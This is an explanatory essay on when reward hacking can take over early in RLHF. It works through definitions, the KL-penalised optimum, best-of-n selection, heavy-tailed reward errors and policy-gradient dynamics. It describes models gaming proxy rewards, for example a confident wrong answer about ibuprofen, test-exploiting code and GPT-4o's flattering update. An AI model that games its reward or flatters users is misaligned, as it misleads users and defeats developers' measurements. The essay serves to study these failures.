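# When reward hacking dominates early in reinforcement learning from human feedback

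## What it means for reward hacking to dominate early

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their outputs. Developers collect people's comparisons of outputs, fit a second model that predicts those comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the second model. The score only approximates what the developers want, so some bad outputs score well. Reward hacking occurs when training makes these outputs more common. Most accounts place it late in training, after a period of real improvement. Whether high-scoring bad outputs can take over near the start, before good outputs do, depends on how often the model initially produced each kind, how the second model scores them, and how the training algorithm shifts probability between them.

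### The training pipeline

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, and train it further on answers that people wrote. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to follow instructions in a suitable style.

People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) formally describes this step using answers sampled from the model that is about to be trained. So the comparisons cover what that model tends to produce, and may cover little else.

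Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The model assigns a number r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers usually assume that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores, through an S-shaped curve. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if the gap is 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance.

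Reinforcement learning comes last. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference, typically the fine-tuned model from which training began. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference: it is the average, over the outputs π now produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier π makes them than π_ref did. The coefficient τ sets the price of that distance. Without this KL penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Not everyone keeps it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*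 (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as recent developers who left it out.

### One prompt, three kinds of output

For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the *policy*, and the *initial policy* is the policy when reinforcement learning starts.

Suppose the prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" A good output warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and suggests checking with a pharmacist. A plain failure discusses the history of aspirin instead. A third output is a long, warm, neatly formatted answer that assures the user the combination is always fine. It is wrong, but raters who know no pharmacology like it, and a reward model fitted to their comparisons gives it a high score, which makes it a *hack*.

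The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, which may come from a reward model, another AI system acting as judge, or an automatic check. The *true reward* is how well the output meets the designers' intent. It is also called gold reward, ground-truth reward or utility. Good outputs score high on both, while hacks have a high proxy reward but a low true reward.

Suppose the proxy reward is 0.9 for a good answer, 1.0 for a hack and 0.1 for a failure, while the true rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that the initial policy produces good answers 20% of the time, hacks 2% and failures 78%. The *hack-to-good ratio*, the probability of hacks divided by that of good answers, is then 0.1. Each output sampled during training is a *rollout*, and its *advantage* is its reward minus the policy's current average, here 0.28. The advantage is therefore +0.62 for a good answer, +0.72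 for a hack and −0.18 for a failure. *Policy gradient* methods, the algorithms that update the policy in RLHF, raise the probability of outputs with positive advantage and lower the rest, so the first update favours both good answers and hacks. Good answers appear ten times as often, but each hack is reinforced slightly more strongly. Much of the theory is about whether the difference in frequency or the difference in advantage has the greater effect on training.

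Real outputs don't divide neatly into hacks and honest solutions, so researchers have to set thresholds. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests and held back a complete set as the true reward. They count a solution as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones, and as robustly honest if it scores at least 0.8 on both. Solutions between these two categories satisfy the proxy and are partly right, and they matter for determining when the problem begins.

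### Three meanings of "dominate"

In the plainest sense, reward hacking dominates when at least half of all rollouts are hacks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines *onset* as the first training step at which hacking reaches that level.

Hacking can also be said to dominate when hacks outnumber correct outputs, regardless of how many outputs fail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides outputs into correct ones, hacks, and ones the check rejects, and tracks the hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted outputs that are hacks. Hacks outnumber correct outputs when this share exceeds one half.

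The remaining meaning ignores counts altogether: true reward falls while proxy reward rises. Moya and colleagues treat this as the signature of reward hacking.

If at least half of rollouts are hacks, good outputs cannot outnumber hacks, because good outputs and failures together make up the rest. Otherwise, none of the three implies another. The table shows three hypothetical runs that use the scores from the ibuprofen example.

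| Run and moment | Good | Hack | Failure | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, start | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| A, later | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| B, start | 1% | 3% | 96% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| B, later | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| C, midway | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| C, later | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.50 |

In run A, half the rollouts end up as hacks, yet true reward rises because good answers also double, with both replacing failures. In run B, which uses a harder prompt, hacks outnumber good answers three to one from the first step, but they never exceed 15% of rollouts and true reward rises slowly. In run C, hacks are a minority of both rollouts and accepted outputs, yet only here does true reward fall. Accepted outputs rise from 70% to 80% of the total, but the hacked share rises from 14% to 38%, and the shift towards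 hacks loses more correct answers than the extra acceptance adds. Moya and colleagues prove that, in their idealised version of training, correctness falls while reward rises exactly when this loss exceeds the gain.

The meanings also differ in practice, because tracking true reward can date the trouble earlier than counting hacks does. In a coding run by Beigi and colleagues, the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Hacks in the strict sense rose sharply only over the last sixty steps, to a ceiling of about 0.65. Before that, partly correct solutions had been replacing fully correct ones.

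*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter test than a fall from a peak. It defines reward hacking as occurring only when the optimised policy has lower true reward than the policy it started from. If run C had started at 0.26, as run A did, its final true reward of 0.50 would not qualify.

### Two meanings of "early"

"Early" can mean after few training steps. Steps are the natural unit for anyone watching a run, but they are hard to compare between runs because a step with a high learning rate changes the policy more than a step with a low one. Deng and colleagues found that the same initial policy began reward hacking at quite different steps when they changed the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the prompts.

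"Early" can also mean at small KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty this divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run a third of the way through its steps has reached only about a ninth of its final KL divergence. An event that looks fairly late by step count can therefore still be early by KL divergence.

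KL divergence has problems as a measure too. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different optimisation methods, because a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour while adding little KL, and changes unrelated to the reward add KL without altering either score. Run A is an example of the first kind of change. Going from 2% hacks to 50% adds about 1.7 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural), provided the mix of outputs within each category stays the same. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score gives a KL of about 6 nats, so a policy can produce hacks half the time and still be close to where it began.

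### The usual expectation

The common view is that true reward first rises and later falls. Lambert describes over-optimisation this way in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF: optimising the proxy improves the true objective early in training and harms it afterwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same pattern in a schematic, where learned reward keeps climbing after true preference has levelled off or turned down. Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of this rise and fall, but they add that their fitted curve for reinforcement learning probably fails near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite, so the measurement is least informative about the very start of training.

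The expectation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the reward model is accurate on the initial policy's outputs. This is reasonable to believe when the comparisons came from that policy, because *coverage* (how well the reward model's training data represents what the policy produces) is then best at the first step and worsens as the policy changes. But Casper and colleagues point out that the data often consists of users' conversations, some of them written without the model, with no guarantee of matching any particular distribution. The reward model can then be wrong about ordinary outputs from the start.

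The other assumption is that the initial policy rarely produces hacks compared with good outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues give a clear example from a traffic simulator where the proxy was average speed. The optimised policy had self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that the highway flowed freely, which human drivers hardly ever do. Hacks are less obviously rare in language, because a fine-tuned model can easily produce a long, confident, wrong answer.

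The two assumptions are separate. Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with true reward over the initial policy's behaviour. At the start of run B that correlation is about 0.45, which is respectable by most standards, yet hacks already outnumber good answers three to one. Most of the correlation comes from the many failures, which score low on both rewards. A reward model can therefore pass a check of its average accuracy even when hacks outnumber good answers among the outputs that training is about to reinforce. Both assumptions are empirical claims about a particular model and reward, so experiments can test them.

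### Evidence from automatic checks

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores outputs instead of a reward model. The program compares an answer with a known solution, runs code against tests, or checks that the output follows a format rule.

These experiments bear on RLHF because it uses the same policy-gradient machinery, which reinforces a high score whatever the reason for it. Moya and colleagues observe that the RLVR objective depends only on the total probability of acceptance, however that splits between correct answers and hacks. The same situation arises in RLHF when a reward model scores a hack like a good answer. Automated checks also make hacks easier to count in RLVR. Deng and colleagues logged 325 runs and more than 19 million rollouts, with a detector for hacks. A comparable count for chat answers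 would require a human to judge each one. The expense of human judgement led Gao and colleagues to use a large reward model in place of people.

The analogy is weakest for the hacks themselves. Exploits of a check tend to be discrete, meaning that a solution either contains the exploit or doesn't. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, for example, one exploit is an object programmed to count as equal to anything, so it passes any test that compares it with the right answer. Researchers can detect it because they know the loophole or have better tests, and Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone would not reveal it. A reward model's errors, by contrast, are graded. Liu and colleagues write true utility as the learned reward plus an error term, which can be any size for any output.

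The errors in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o were a matter of degree. As Lambert recounts it, the training included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the resulting model would validate nearly anything a user told it. The new version did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in comparison tests, but expert testers reported that it felt off. OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. No particular degree of flattery makes an answer a hack, so determining whether half of rollouts are hacks requires picking a threshold first.

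Coding and chat tasks also differ in how often the initial policy produces good outputs. Liu and colleagues note that positive signals may be rare under automatic checks. On a hard programming problem, the initial policy may almost never find a correct solution, in which case even a rare exploit can outnumber correct solutions, as in run B. Most chat prompts have plenty of adequate answers, so coding experiments may overstate how readily hacking dominates early in RLHF. They could also understate it, because a large share of the initial policy's chat outputs may already be slightly too flattering or too long, whereas tricks with test files are often almost absent at first.

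## Theory: reweighting the initial policy by reward

Starting frequencies matter because the policy that maximises the RLHF objective with a KL penalty is a reweighted copy of the initial policy. It keeps every output the initial policy could produce and multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its proxy reward. An output's initial probability and proxy reward therefore determine its share at the optimum, and a short calculation shows when hacks overtake good outputs.

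### The formula for the optimum

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the initial policy's probability of output y, r(y) the output's proxy reward, and β the price of KL divergence, which appeared earlier as τ. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the best policy with a standard argument. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the objective, so an extra sliver of probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. At output y it is worth r(y) − β − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is the reward less the increase in the KL charge. Setting this to the same constant for every output and solving for π gives

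$$\pi_\beta(y) \;=\; \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}$$

where Z_β is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one.

When β is large, the factor e^{r/β} is close to 1 for every output, so the policy stays close to the initial policy. As β falls, probability shifts increasingly toward high-scoring outputs, and as β approaches 0, all of it goes to the highest-scoring output that the initial policy can produce. An output that the initial policy never produces keeps zero probability, whatever its score.

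Gans proves that if proxy reward equals true quality, the reweighted policy is at least as likely as the initial one to clear any quality threshold, at every β. Reweighting can therefore do harm only through outputs whose proxy reward differs from their true quality.

### When hacks overtake good outputs

Write p_h and p_g for the initial probabilities of a hack and a good output, and Δ for the hack's lead in proxy reward, r_h − r_g. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other cancels Z_β and leaves the hack-to-good ratio at the optimum:

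$$\frac{\pi_\beta(h)}{\pi_\beta(g)} \;=\; \frac{p_h}{p_g}\; e^{\,\Delta/\beta}$$

If hacks start out rarer but score higher, they overtake good outputs once

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \;>\; \frac{\ln (p_g/p_h)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose good answers make up 20% of the initial policy's outputs and hacks one in 10,000, and a hack earns 3 points more reward than a good answer. The initial odds against the hack are 2,000 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, so the crossing comes at β = 3/7.6 ≈ 0.39. Rarity offers limited protection because the crossing depends only on the logarithm of the odds. Making the hack ten times rarer lowers the crossing from 0.39 to 0.30, while halving its reward advantage lowers it to 0.20.

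We can calculate the full mix of outputs once we also assign scores to the remaining ones. Suppose failures score 0, good answers score 2 and hacks score 5. Suppose also that true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for anything else, so average true reward is the share of good answers.

| β | Good | Hack | Failure | Average proxy reward | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 20% | 0.01% | 80% | 0.40 | 0 |
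| 1 | 64% | 0.6% | 35% | 1.32 | 0.5 |
| 0.58 | 82% | 7% | 10% | 2.01 | 1.4 |
| 0.395 | 49.5% | 49.2% | 1.3% | 3.45 | 4.6 |
| 0.33 | 18% | 81% | 0.2% | 4.44 | 7.3 |

As β decreases, true reward quadruples and then collapses, which is the usual expectation. It peaks at β = 0.58, when hacks are still only 7% of outputs. Hacks outnumber good answers below β = 0.39, and true reward drops below its starting value at about β = 0.33.

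Whether the crossing counts as early depends on whether it is measured by β or by KL divergence from the initial policy. If failures have nearly vanished by the crossing, the policy there is half good answers and half hacks, and its KL divergence is about ½ ln(1/(4 p_g p_h)). This distance depends only on the starting frequencies, while the β at the crossing also depends on the score gap. Hacks that start out common but score only slightly higher than good answers therefore take over late as β falls, but early in KL. In the ibuprofen example, good answers also started at 20%, but hacks started at 2% and led by just 0.1. That crossing needs a very low β, about 0.043, yet it is only 2.1 nats from the initial policy, compared with 4.6 nats in the table above.

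On some prompts, hacks are more common than good answers from the start, so there is no crossing. In run B, the harder prompt in the earlier table, hacks outnumbered good answers three to one before training. If hacks also score higher, by any amount, the ratio at the optimum is larger than this at every β. If the two score the same, as they do when an automatic check accepts both, the optimum keeps the initial ratio and only failures become less likely.

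"Hack" and "good output" usually name large classes of outputs with many different scores. The formula still holds if the single exponential is replaced by the average of e^{r/β} over each class. For a given mean score, this average is higher when scores are more spread out. Suppose hacks and good answers have the same mean score, but hack scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 while good answers all score the same. At β = 0.5, this spread alone multiplies the ratio of hacks to good answers by about 7. As β falls further, the ratio depends mostly on the few highest scores in each class, so the mean score measured on ordinary outputs becomes a poor guide to the outputs that optimisation will produce.

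### The first movement of true reward

The same formula shows which way true reward moves at the start. Let u(y) be the true reward and let t = 1/β measure the strength of optimisation, so that t = 0 is the initial policy. Under the reweighted policy the average true reward is the sum of π₀(y) u(y) e^{t r(y)} divided by the sum of π₀(y) e^{t r(y)}. Differentiating this quotient with respect to t gives

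$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[u] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_t[u\,r] - \mathbb{E}_t[u]\,\mathbb{E}_t[r] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_t(u, r)$$

So at every strength of optimisation, true reward rises if it covaries positively with proxy reward under the policy at that point, and falls if the covariance is negative. At t = 0 the covariance is over the initial policy's outputs, so a developer can estimate it before training, given a sample of those outputs and a trusted measure of their quality.

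A positive covariance at the start guarantees only that true reward improves at first, because the covariance changes as the policy does. In the example, it starts at 0.32. Only good answers have any true reward there, so the covariance equals their share multiplied by their score of 2 minus the average score. Once hacks pull the average above 2, good answers have a negative advantage and their share shrinks. The average passes 2 at β = 0.58, where true reward peaks in the table.

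True reward falls from the start only if the initial policy's average proxy reward exceeds a good answer's score. With these scores and 20% good answers, hacks would have to make up more than 32% of the initial policy's outputs. That is a large share, so an initial decline looks unlikely when the alternative to a good answer is a worthless one.

When ordinary outputs are already decent, a much smaller share of hacks is enough to make true reward fall at first. If the scores stay the same but the plain answers that score 0 have a true reward of 0.8 instead of 0, as on a chat prompt where most replies are adequate, the initial covariance turns negative once hacks exceed about 1.7% of outputs. Replacing an adequate answer with a good one gains little true reward, while replacing it with a hack loses a lot. A policy that starts out good at a task can therefore be more prone to early decline than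 one that mostly fails, even when the reward model makes the same errors.

Gans models the disagreement between score and quality by setting the proxy reward to αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality and s is a spurious feature, such as confident tone, that raters reward but that does not make an answer acceptable. At the optimum, the share of outputs at each quality level is its initial share multiplied by e^{αq/β} and by the average of e^{(1−α)s/β} among outputs of that quality.

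If the spurious feature is unrelated to quality, the second factor is the same at every quality level and cancels. True quality still rises, but optimisation is weaker, as though β were larger by a factor of 1/α. True quality can fall only if the feature is stronger, or more variable, among poor outputs than among good ones. The second factor can then outweigh the first as β falls. Gans gives a small example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable answers although the reward looked predictive in the training data.

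### Correlation as a definition

The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require of a reasonable proxy is the covariance of true and proxy reward divided by their two standard deviations:

$$\rho \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r}\cdot\frac{u-\bar u}{\sigma_u}\right] \;>\; 0$$

where the bars and sigmas are the averages and standard deviations under a reference policy, here the initial one. They call such a proxy *hackable* if maximising it leaves true reward below the reference policy's. The correlation requirement excludes scores that were never sensible. Without it, training on the negative of the true reward would count as reward hacking, when it is just a bad choice of target.

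Correlation and covariance share a sign, so optimising any score that meets this requirement on a single prompt improves true reward at first. The definition therefore excludes hacking that lowers true reward from the start on that prompt. In a chat example with 5% hacks, the covariance is negative, so the score would not count as a proxy. This convention is reasonable, but it excludes one of the ways that bad outputs can take over early from the definition of reward hacking.

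We also can't infer much about later training from a high initial correlation. In the three-output example, ρ is 0.998 at the start because hacks are so rare that they barely affect it, but the proxy is still hackable.

Correlation measured across many prompts can also mislead because developers choose the prompts, so reweighting only moves probability between answers to the same prompt. A reward model may give high scores on easy questions, which the policy answers well, and low scores on hard ones, which it answers badly. The pooled correlation is then positive even if, on each question, a flattering wrong answer outscores the right one. The covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts, predicts how true reward first changes.

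What the correlation does support is a guarantee that weakens with distance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy π that produces only outputs the reference policy could,

$$\frac{\text{gain in } u}{\sigma_u} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{gain in } r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right)$$

The χ² divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over π's outputs, minus 1. It is much more sensitive to rare outputs than KL, because KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.395 raises KL from 0.5 to 4.6 nats and raises χ² from 1.6 to about 2,400, with almost all of that χ² coming from the hack. The bound is nearly exact in this case, since it stays positive until β falls to about 0.33, where true reward falls below its initial value.

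They took this as a reason to penalise χ² instead of KL, and tested it in RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The initial policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With each penalty at its best setting, the median true reward over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². Using a penalty clearly matters here, but the difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27.

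### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling optimises against a proxy with no training at all. A developer draws n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If hacks have the top score, the procedure returns a hack whenever at least one turns up among the n draws, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-p_h)^n$$

If a hack appears once in 10,000 answers, the chance of drawing at least one hack in n answers is 1% at n = 100, 9.5% at n = 1,000 and 50% at about n = 6,900. A good answer is selected when the draws contain at least one good answer and no hack. If 20% of answers are good, the chance of this is 89% at n = 10, peaks at 99.6% around n = 35 and then slowly declines.

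The peak under the KL-penalised optimum was only 82% for the same three outputs. The difference arises because best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a lead of 3 points counts the same as a lead of 0.01. This favours good answers when hacks are rare and score far above everything else, but it hurts them when hacks are common and score only slightly higher. In the ibuprofen example, best-of-n returns a hack half the time by n = 35, and good answers peak at 74%, compared with 82% for the KL-penalised optimum.

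Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the whole curve of true reward against n. They replace each score by its rank u, where 0 is the lowest proxy reward the initial policy produces and 1 the highest, so that u is uniform under the initial policy. The winner of n draws has density n u^{n−1}. If v(u) is the average true reward of answers at rank u, the average true reward of the winner is

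$$f(n) \;=\; \int_0^1 v(u)\, n\,u^{\,n-1}\, du$$

Their main theorem is that f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. True reward can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), fall and then rise (reward grokking), or fall from the first extra sample onwards. The proof relies on how the density shifts towards high ranks as n grows, and they extend the result to other methods with the same property, including the exponential reweighting above.

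The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Let true reward be 1 for answers ranked between 0.45 and 0.55 or between 0.995 and 0.999, and 0 for all others. The average true reward of the best-of-n winner is then 0.104 at n = 1, 0.108 at n = 2, 0.041 at n = 10, 0.536 at n = 400 and 0.361 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction three times. The claim holds for best-of-n if v changes direction at most once, that is, if quality rises with score up to some rank and declines beyond it, or the reverse. This is plausible for a reward model with one main flaw. If there are several kinds of hack at different score levels, true reward may fall and recover more than once.

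Going from one sample to two changes average true reward by twice the covariance between true reward and rank, so the covariance condition applies here too, with ranks in place of scores. If n is treated as continuous, the slope formula of Khalaf and colleagues at n = 1 weights each answer's true reward by 1 + ln u. This weight is at most 1, but it is negative for the lowest-ranked 37% of answers and falls without limit towards the bottom. The first gains therefore come largely from discarding the answers that score worst. A reward model that gives terrible answers low scores will produce an initial improvement even if it ranks the high-scoring answers badly.

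They also had Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, generate 60,000 summaries of one post. They made the proxy match the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. With only the top 5% reversed, a softer selection rule, tuned with knowledge of the true reward, did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from around 50 samples on. This is unsurprising because, by the formula for picking a hack, at least half of the selected summaries come from the top 5% once n reaches 14.

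To connect sampling with training, the same paper introduces a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniform, this variant comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalised optimum with the same average proxy reward. The paper treats uniform scores as a harmless simplification, which is true for best-of-n, where only ranks matter, but not for RLHF. In RLHF, the factor e^{r/β} depends on the raw score, so converting scores to ranks erases the difference between a hack that leads by 3 points and one that leads by 300.

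### Heavy-tailed errors

The extreme case is a proxy with no ceiling on its errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write proxy reward as U = V + X, with V the true utility and X the error, and ask how the answer depends on how fast large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

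$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal distributions and all bounded quantities are light-tailed, while wealth and financial returns are standard examples of heavy tails. If proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, Z_β is infinite at every β, so the formula for the optimum fails. The objective then has no maximum, however large the KL penalty.

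Their first theorem explains why. Given any heavy-tailed distribution, some other distribution has an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as small as one likes. The proof constructs it directly. Pick a very high threshold T and raise the total probability of values above T to c/T, keeping their relative proportions. Values above T then contribute at least c to the average. The KL cost is at most about

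$$\frac{c}{T}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(X>T)}$$

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than T, so the penalty goes to zero as T rises while the contribution to the average stays constant.

Suppose the score is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. With c = 10 and T = 1,000, the new policy produces scores above 1,000 in one of every 100 outputs. Its average score is about 15 points higher than the initial policy's, and its KL divergence from that policy is 0.15 nats. With T = 1,000,000, it produces scores above 1,000,000 in only one of every 100,000 outputs. The average still rises by about 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by the same amount would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

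The second theorem shows that if KL is bounded, the average of a light-tailed quantity is bounded too, and approaches its value under the initial policy as KL goes to zero. Some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with KL close to zero, so if true utility is light-tailed, theirs is almost the same as the initial policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. Another theorem extends the result to language models, which generate output token by token and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text.

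Hacking does not dominate such a policy in any of the three senses. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post with the same core results, points out that the policy matches the initial policy nearly all the time. Hacks stay very rare, good outputs are about as common as before, and true reward does not fall. But a higher training score no longer indicates any improvement, because the entire gain comes from a few outputs with absurdly high scores.

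By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the true utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. The factor e^{U/β} equals e^{V/β} times e^{X/β}. Because error and utility are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true utility, which is reweighted exactly as if there were no error, as long as the averages involved are finite. This matches the mixture model above, in which a spurious feature unrelated to quality did no lasting harm.

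It is not sufficient for the error to meet the weaker conditions of being light-tailed and averaging zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Outputs with utility between −1 and 1 have errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. Among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold, mediocre ones with large positive errors far outnumber excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues state that the average utility of the selected outputs tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is in fact 1, because the better mediocre outputs need slightly smaller errors to pass, but their point stands that selection soon stops producing better outputs.

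The paper tests two real reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked like a bell curve. Starling's scores were ambiguous on random tokens, with one outlier, but close to a bell curve on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, which are the more relevant input.

Sampling reveals little about outputs too rare to appear in the sample, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama was astronomically unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. So neither model seems to offer the enormous scores at low KL divergence that the theorem requires, though the search may have missed some. Both models are small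 and date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests measure the tail of the whole reward, so the conclusion about the tail of the error is an inference.

A proxy with light tails can still be hacked. In the three-output example, the maximum score is only 5, but hacks still take over below β = 0.39 because the error is concentrated on bad outputs instead of being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence is the likely reason Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with reward models that were presumably also light-tailed, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails. They recommend capping the reward, which rules out the catastrophic case caused by heavy tails but does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation like that in the example.

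### Optima and training runs

These results describe where optimisation would settle at a given β or n. Each row of the table, from β = 1 to β = 0.33, is the end point of a different run, not a stage in a single run. A run fixes β, or adjusts it slowly, and moves from the initial policy towards one optimum by sampling and updating. It may stop well short of that optimum, and the formula does not require it to pass through the optima in the rows above.

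Sampling is the most obvious gap. At the optimum for β = 0.33, 81% of answers are hacks. But a policy that produces one hack in 10,000 answers, with 512 rollouts of the prompt per update, will take about 20 updates on average to produce its first. Until then, training reinforces only good answers. The heavy-tailed example is more extreme, because the initial policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above 1,000. Even 19 million rollouts, the number Deng and colleagues collected, would have only about a 2% chance of including such a score. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* similarly objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn such a policy, and that developers could then spot them as outliers. The post's author accepted the criticism and changed a claim that detection was impossible to say that it was difficult.

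The formula also treats each output's probability as a separate quantity. But a neural network shares its parameters across outputs, so reinforcing a long, confident, correct answer can make long, confident, wrong ones more likely before the policy has sampled any of them.

Without a KL penalty, the theory predicts even less about timing. Setting β to zero puts all the probability on the top-scoring output, so if any hack outscores every good answer, the predicted final policy only hacks, whether the hack's initial frequency was 10% or one in a billion. The initial frequency can then matter only through its effect on the path of training, which depends on how policy-gradient updates move probability at each step.

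## Theory: how policy-gradient training moves probability

Policy-gradient updates raise the probability of a common output faster than that of a rare one with the same advantage, so starting frequencies strongly affect the path of training. An output that starts out common, whether good or a hack, can become dominant first even if a rarer one scores higher.

### The growth of a single logit

A softmax policy gives each output y a number θ_y, called its logit, and makes the output's probability p_y proportional to e^{θ_y}. In the simplest version, each logit can be changed independently, so changing one affects the probabilities of other outputs only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

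Raising θ_y by a small amount ε raises p_y by ε p_y(1 − p_y) and lowers every other probability p_z by ε p_y p_z. If r_y is the proxy reward of y and V is the policy's average proxy reward, V changes by

$$\varepsilon\,p_y\Big[(1-p_y)\,r_y-\sum_{z\ne y}p_z\,r_z\Big]\;=\;\varepsilon\,p_y\,(r_y-V)$$

Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on V, so

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}\;=\;p_y\,(r_y-V)$$

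where t is training time, meaning the number of (small) steps multiplied by the learning rate. A logit therefore grows at the output's probability times its advantage.

The factor p_y comes from the softmax. When an output is rare, a given change in its logit moves less probability, so V is less sensitive to that logit. This is separate from the fact that rare outputs seldom appear among the rollouts, because the derivation involves no sampling and the factor remains when training uses the exact gradient over all possible outputs.

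### When the hack gains on the good output

The logarithm of the hack-to-good ratio is θ_h − θ_g, so the ratio rises exactly when

$$p_h\,(r_h-V)\;>\;p_g\,(r_g-V)$$

Suppose failures score 0, good outputs 0.8 and hacks 1. If the initial policy produces good outputs 20% of the time and hacks 2% of the time, the expected score V is 0.18. The good output's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.18) = 0.124 and the hack's at 0.02 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.016, so the good output pulls further ahead despite its lower score. If each starts at 2%, V is 0.036 and the rates are 0.0153 for the good output and 0.0193 for the hack, so the hack pulls ahead from the first step.

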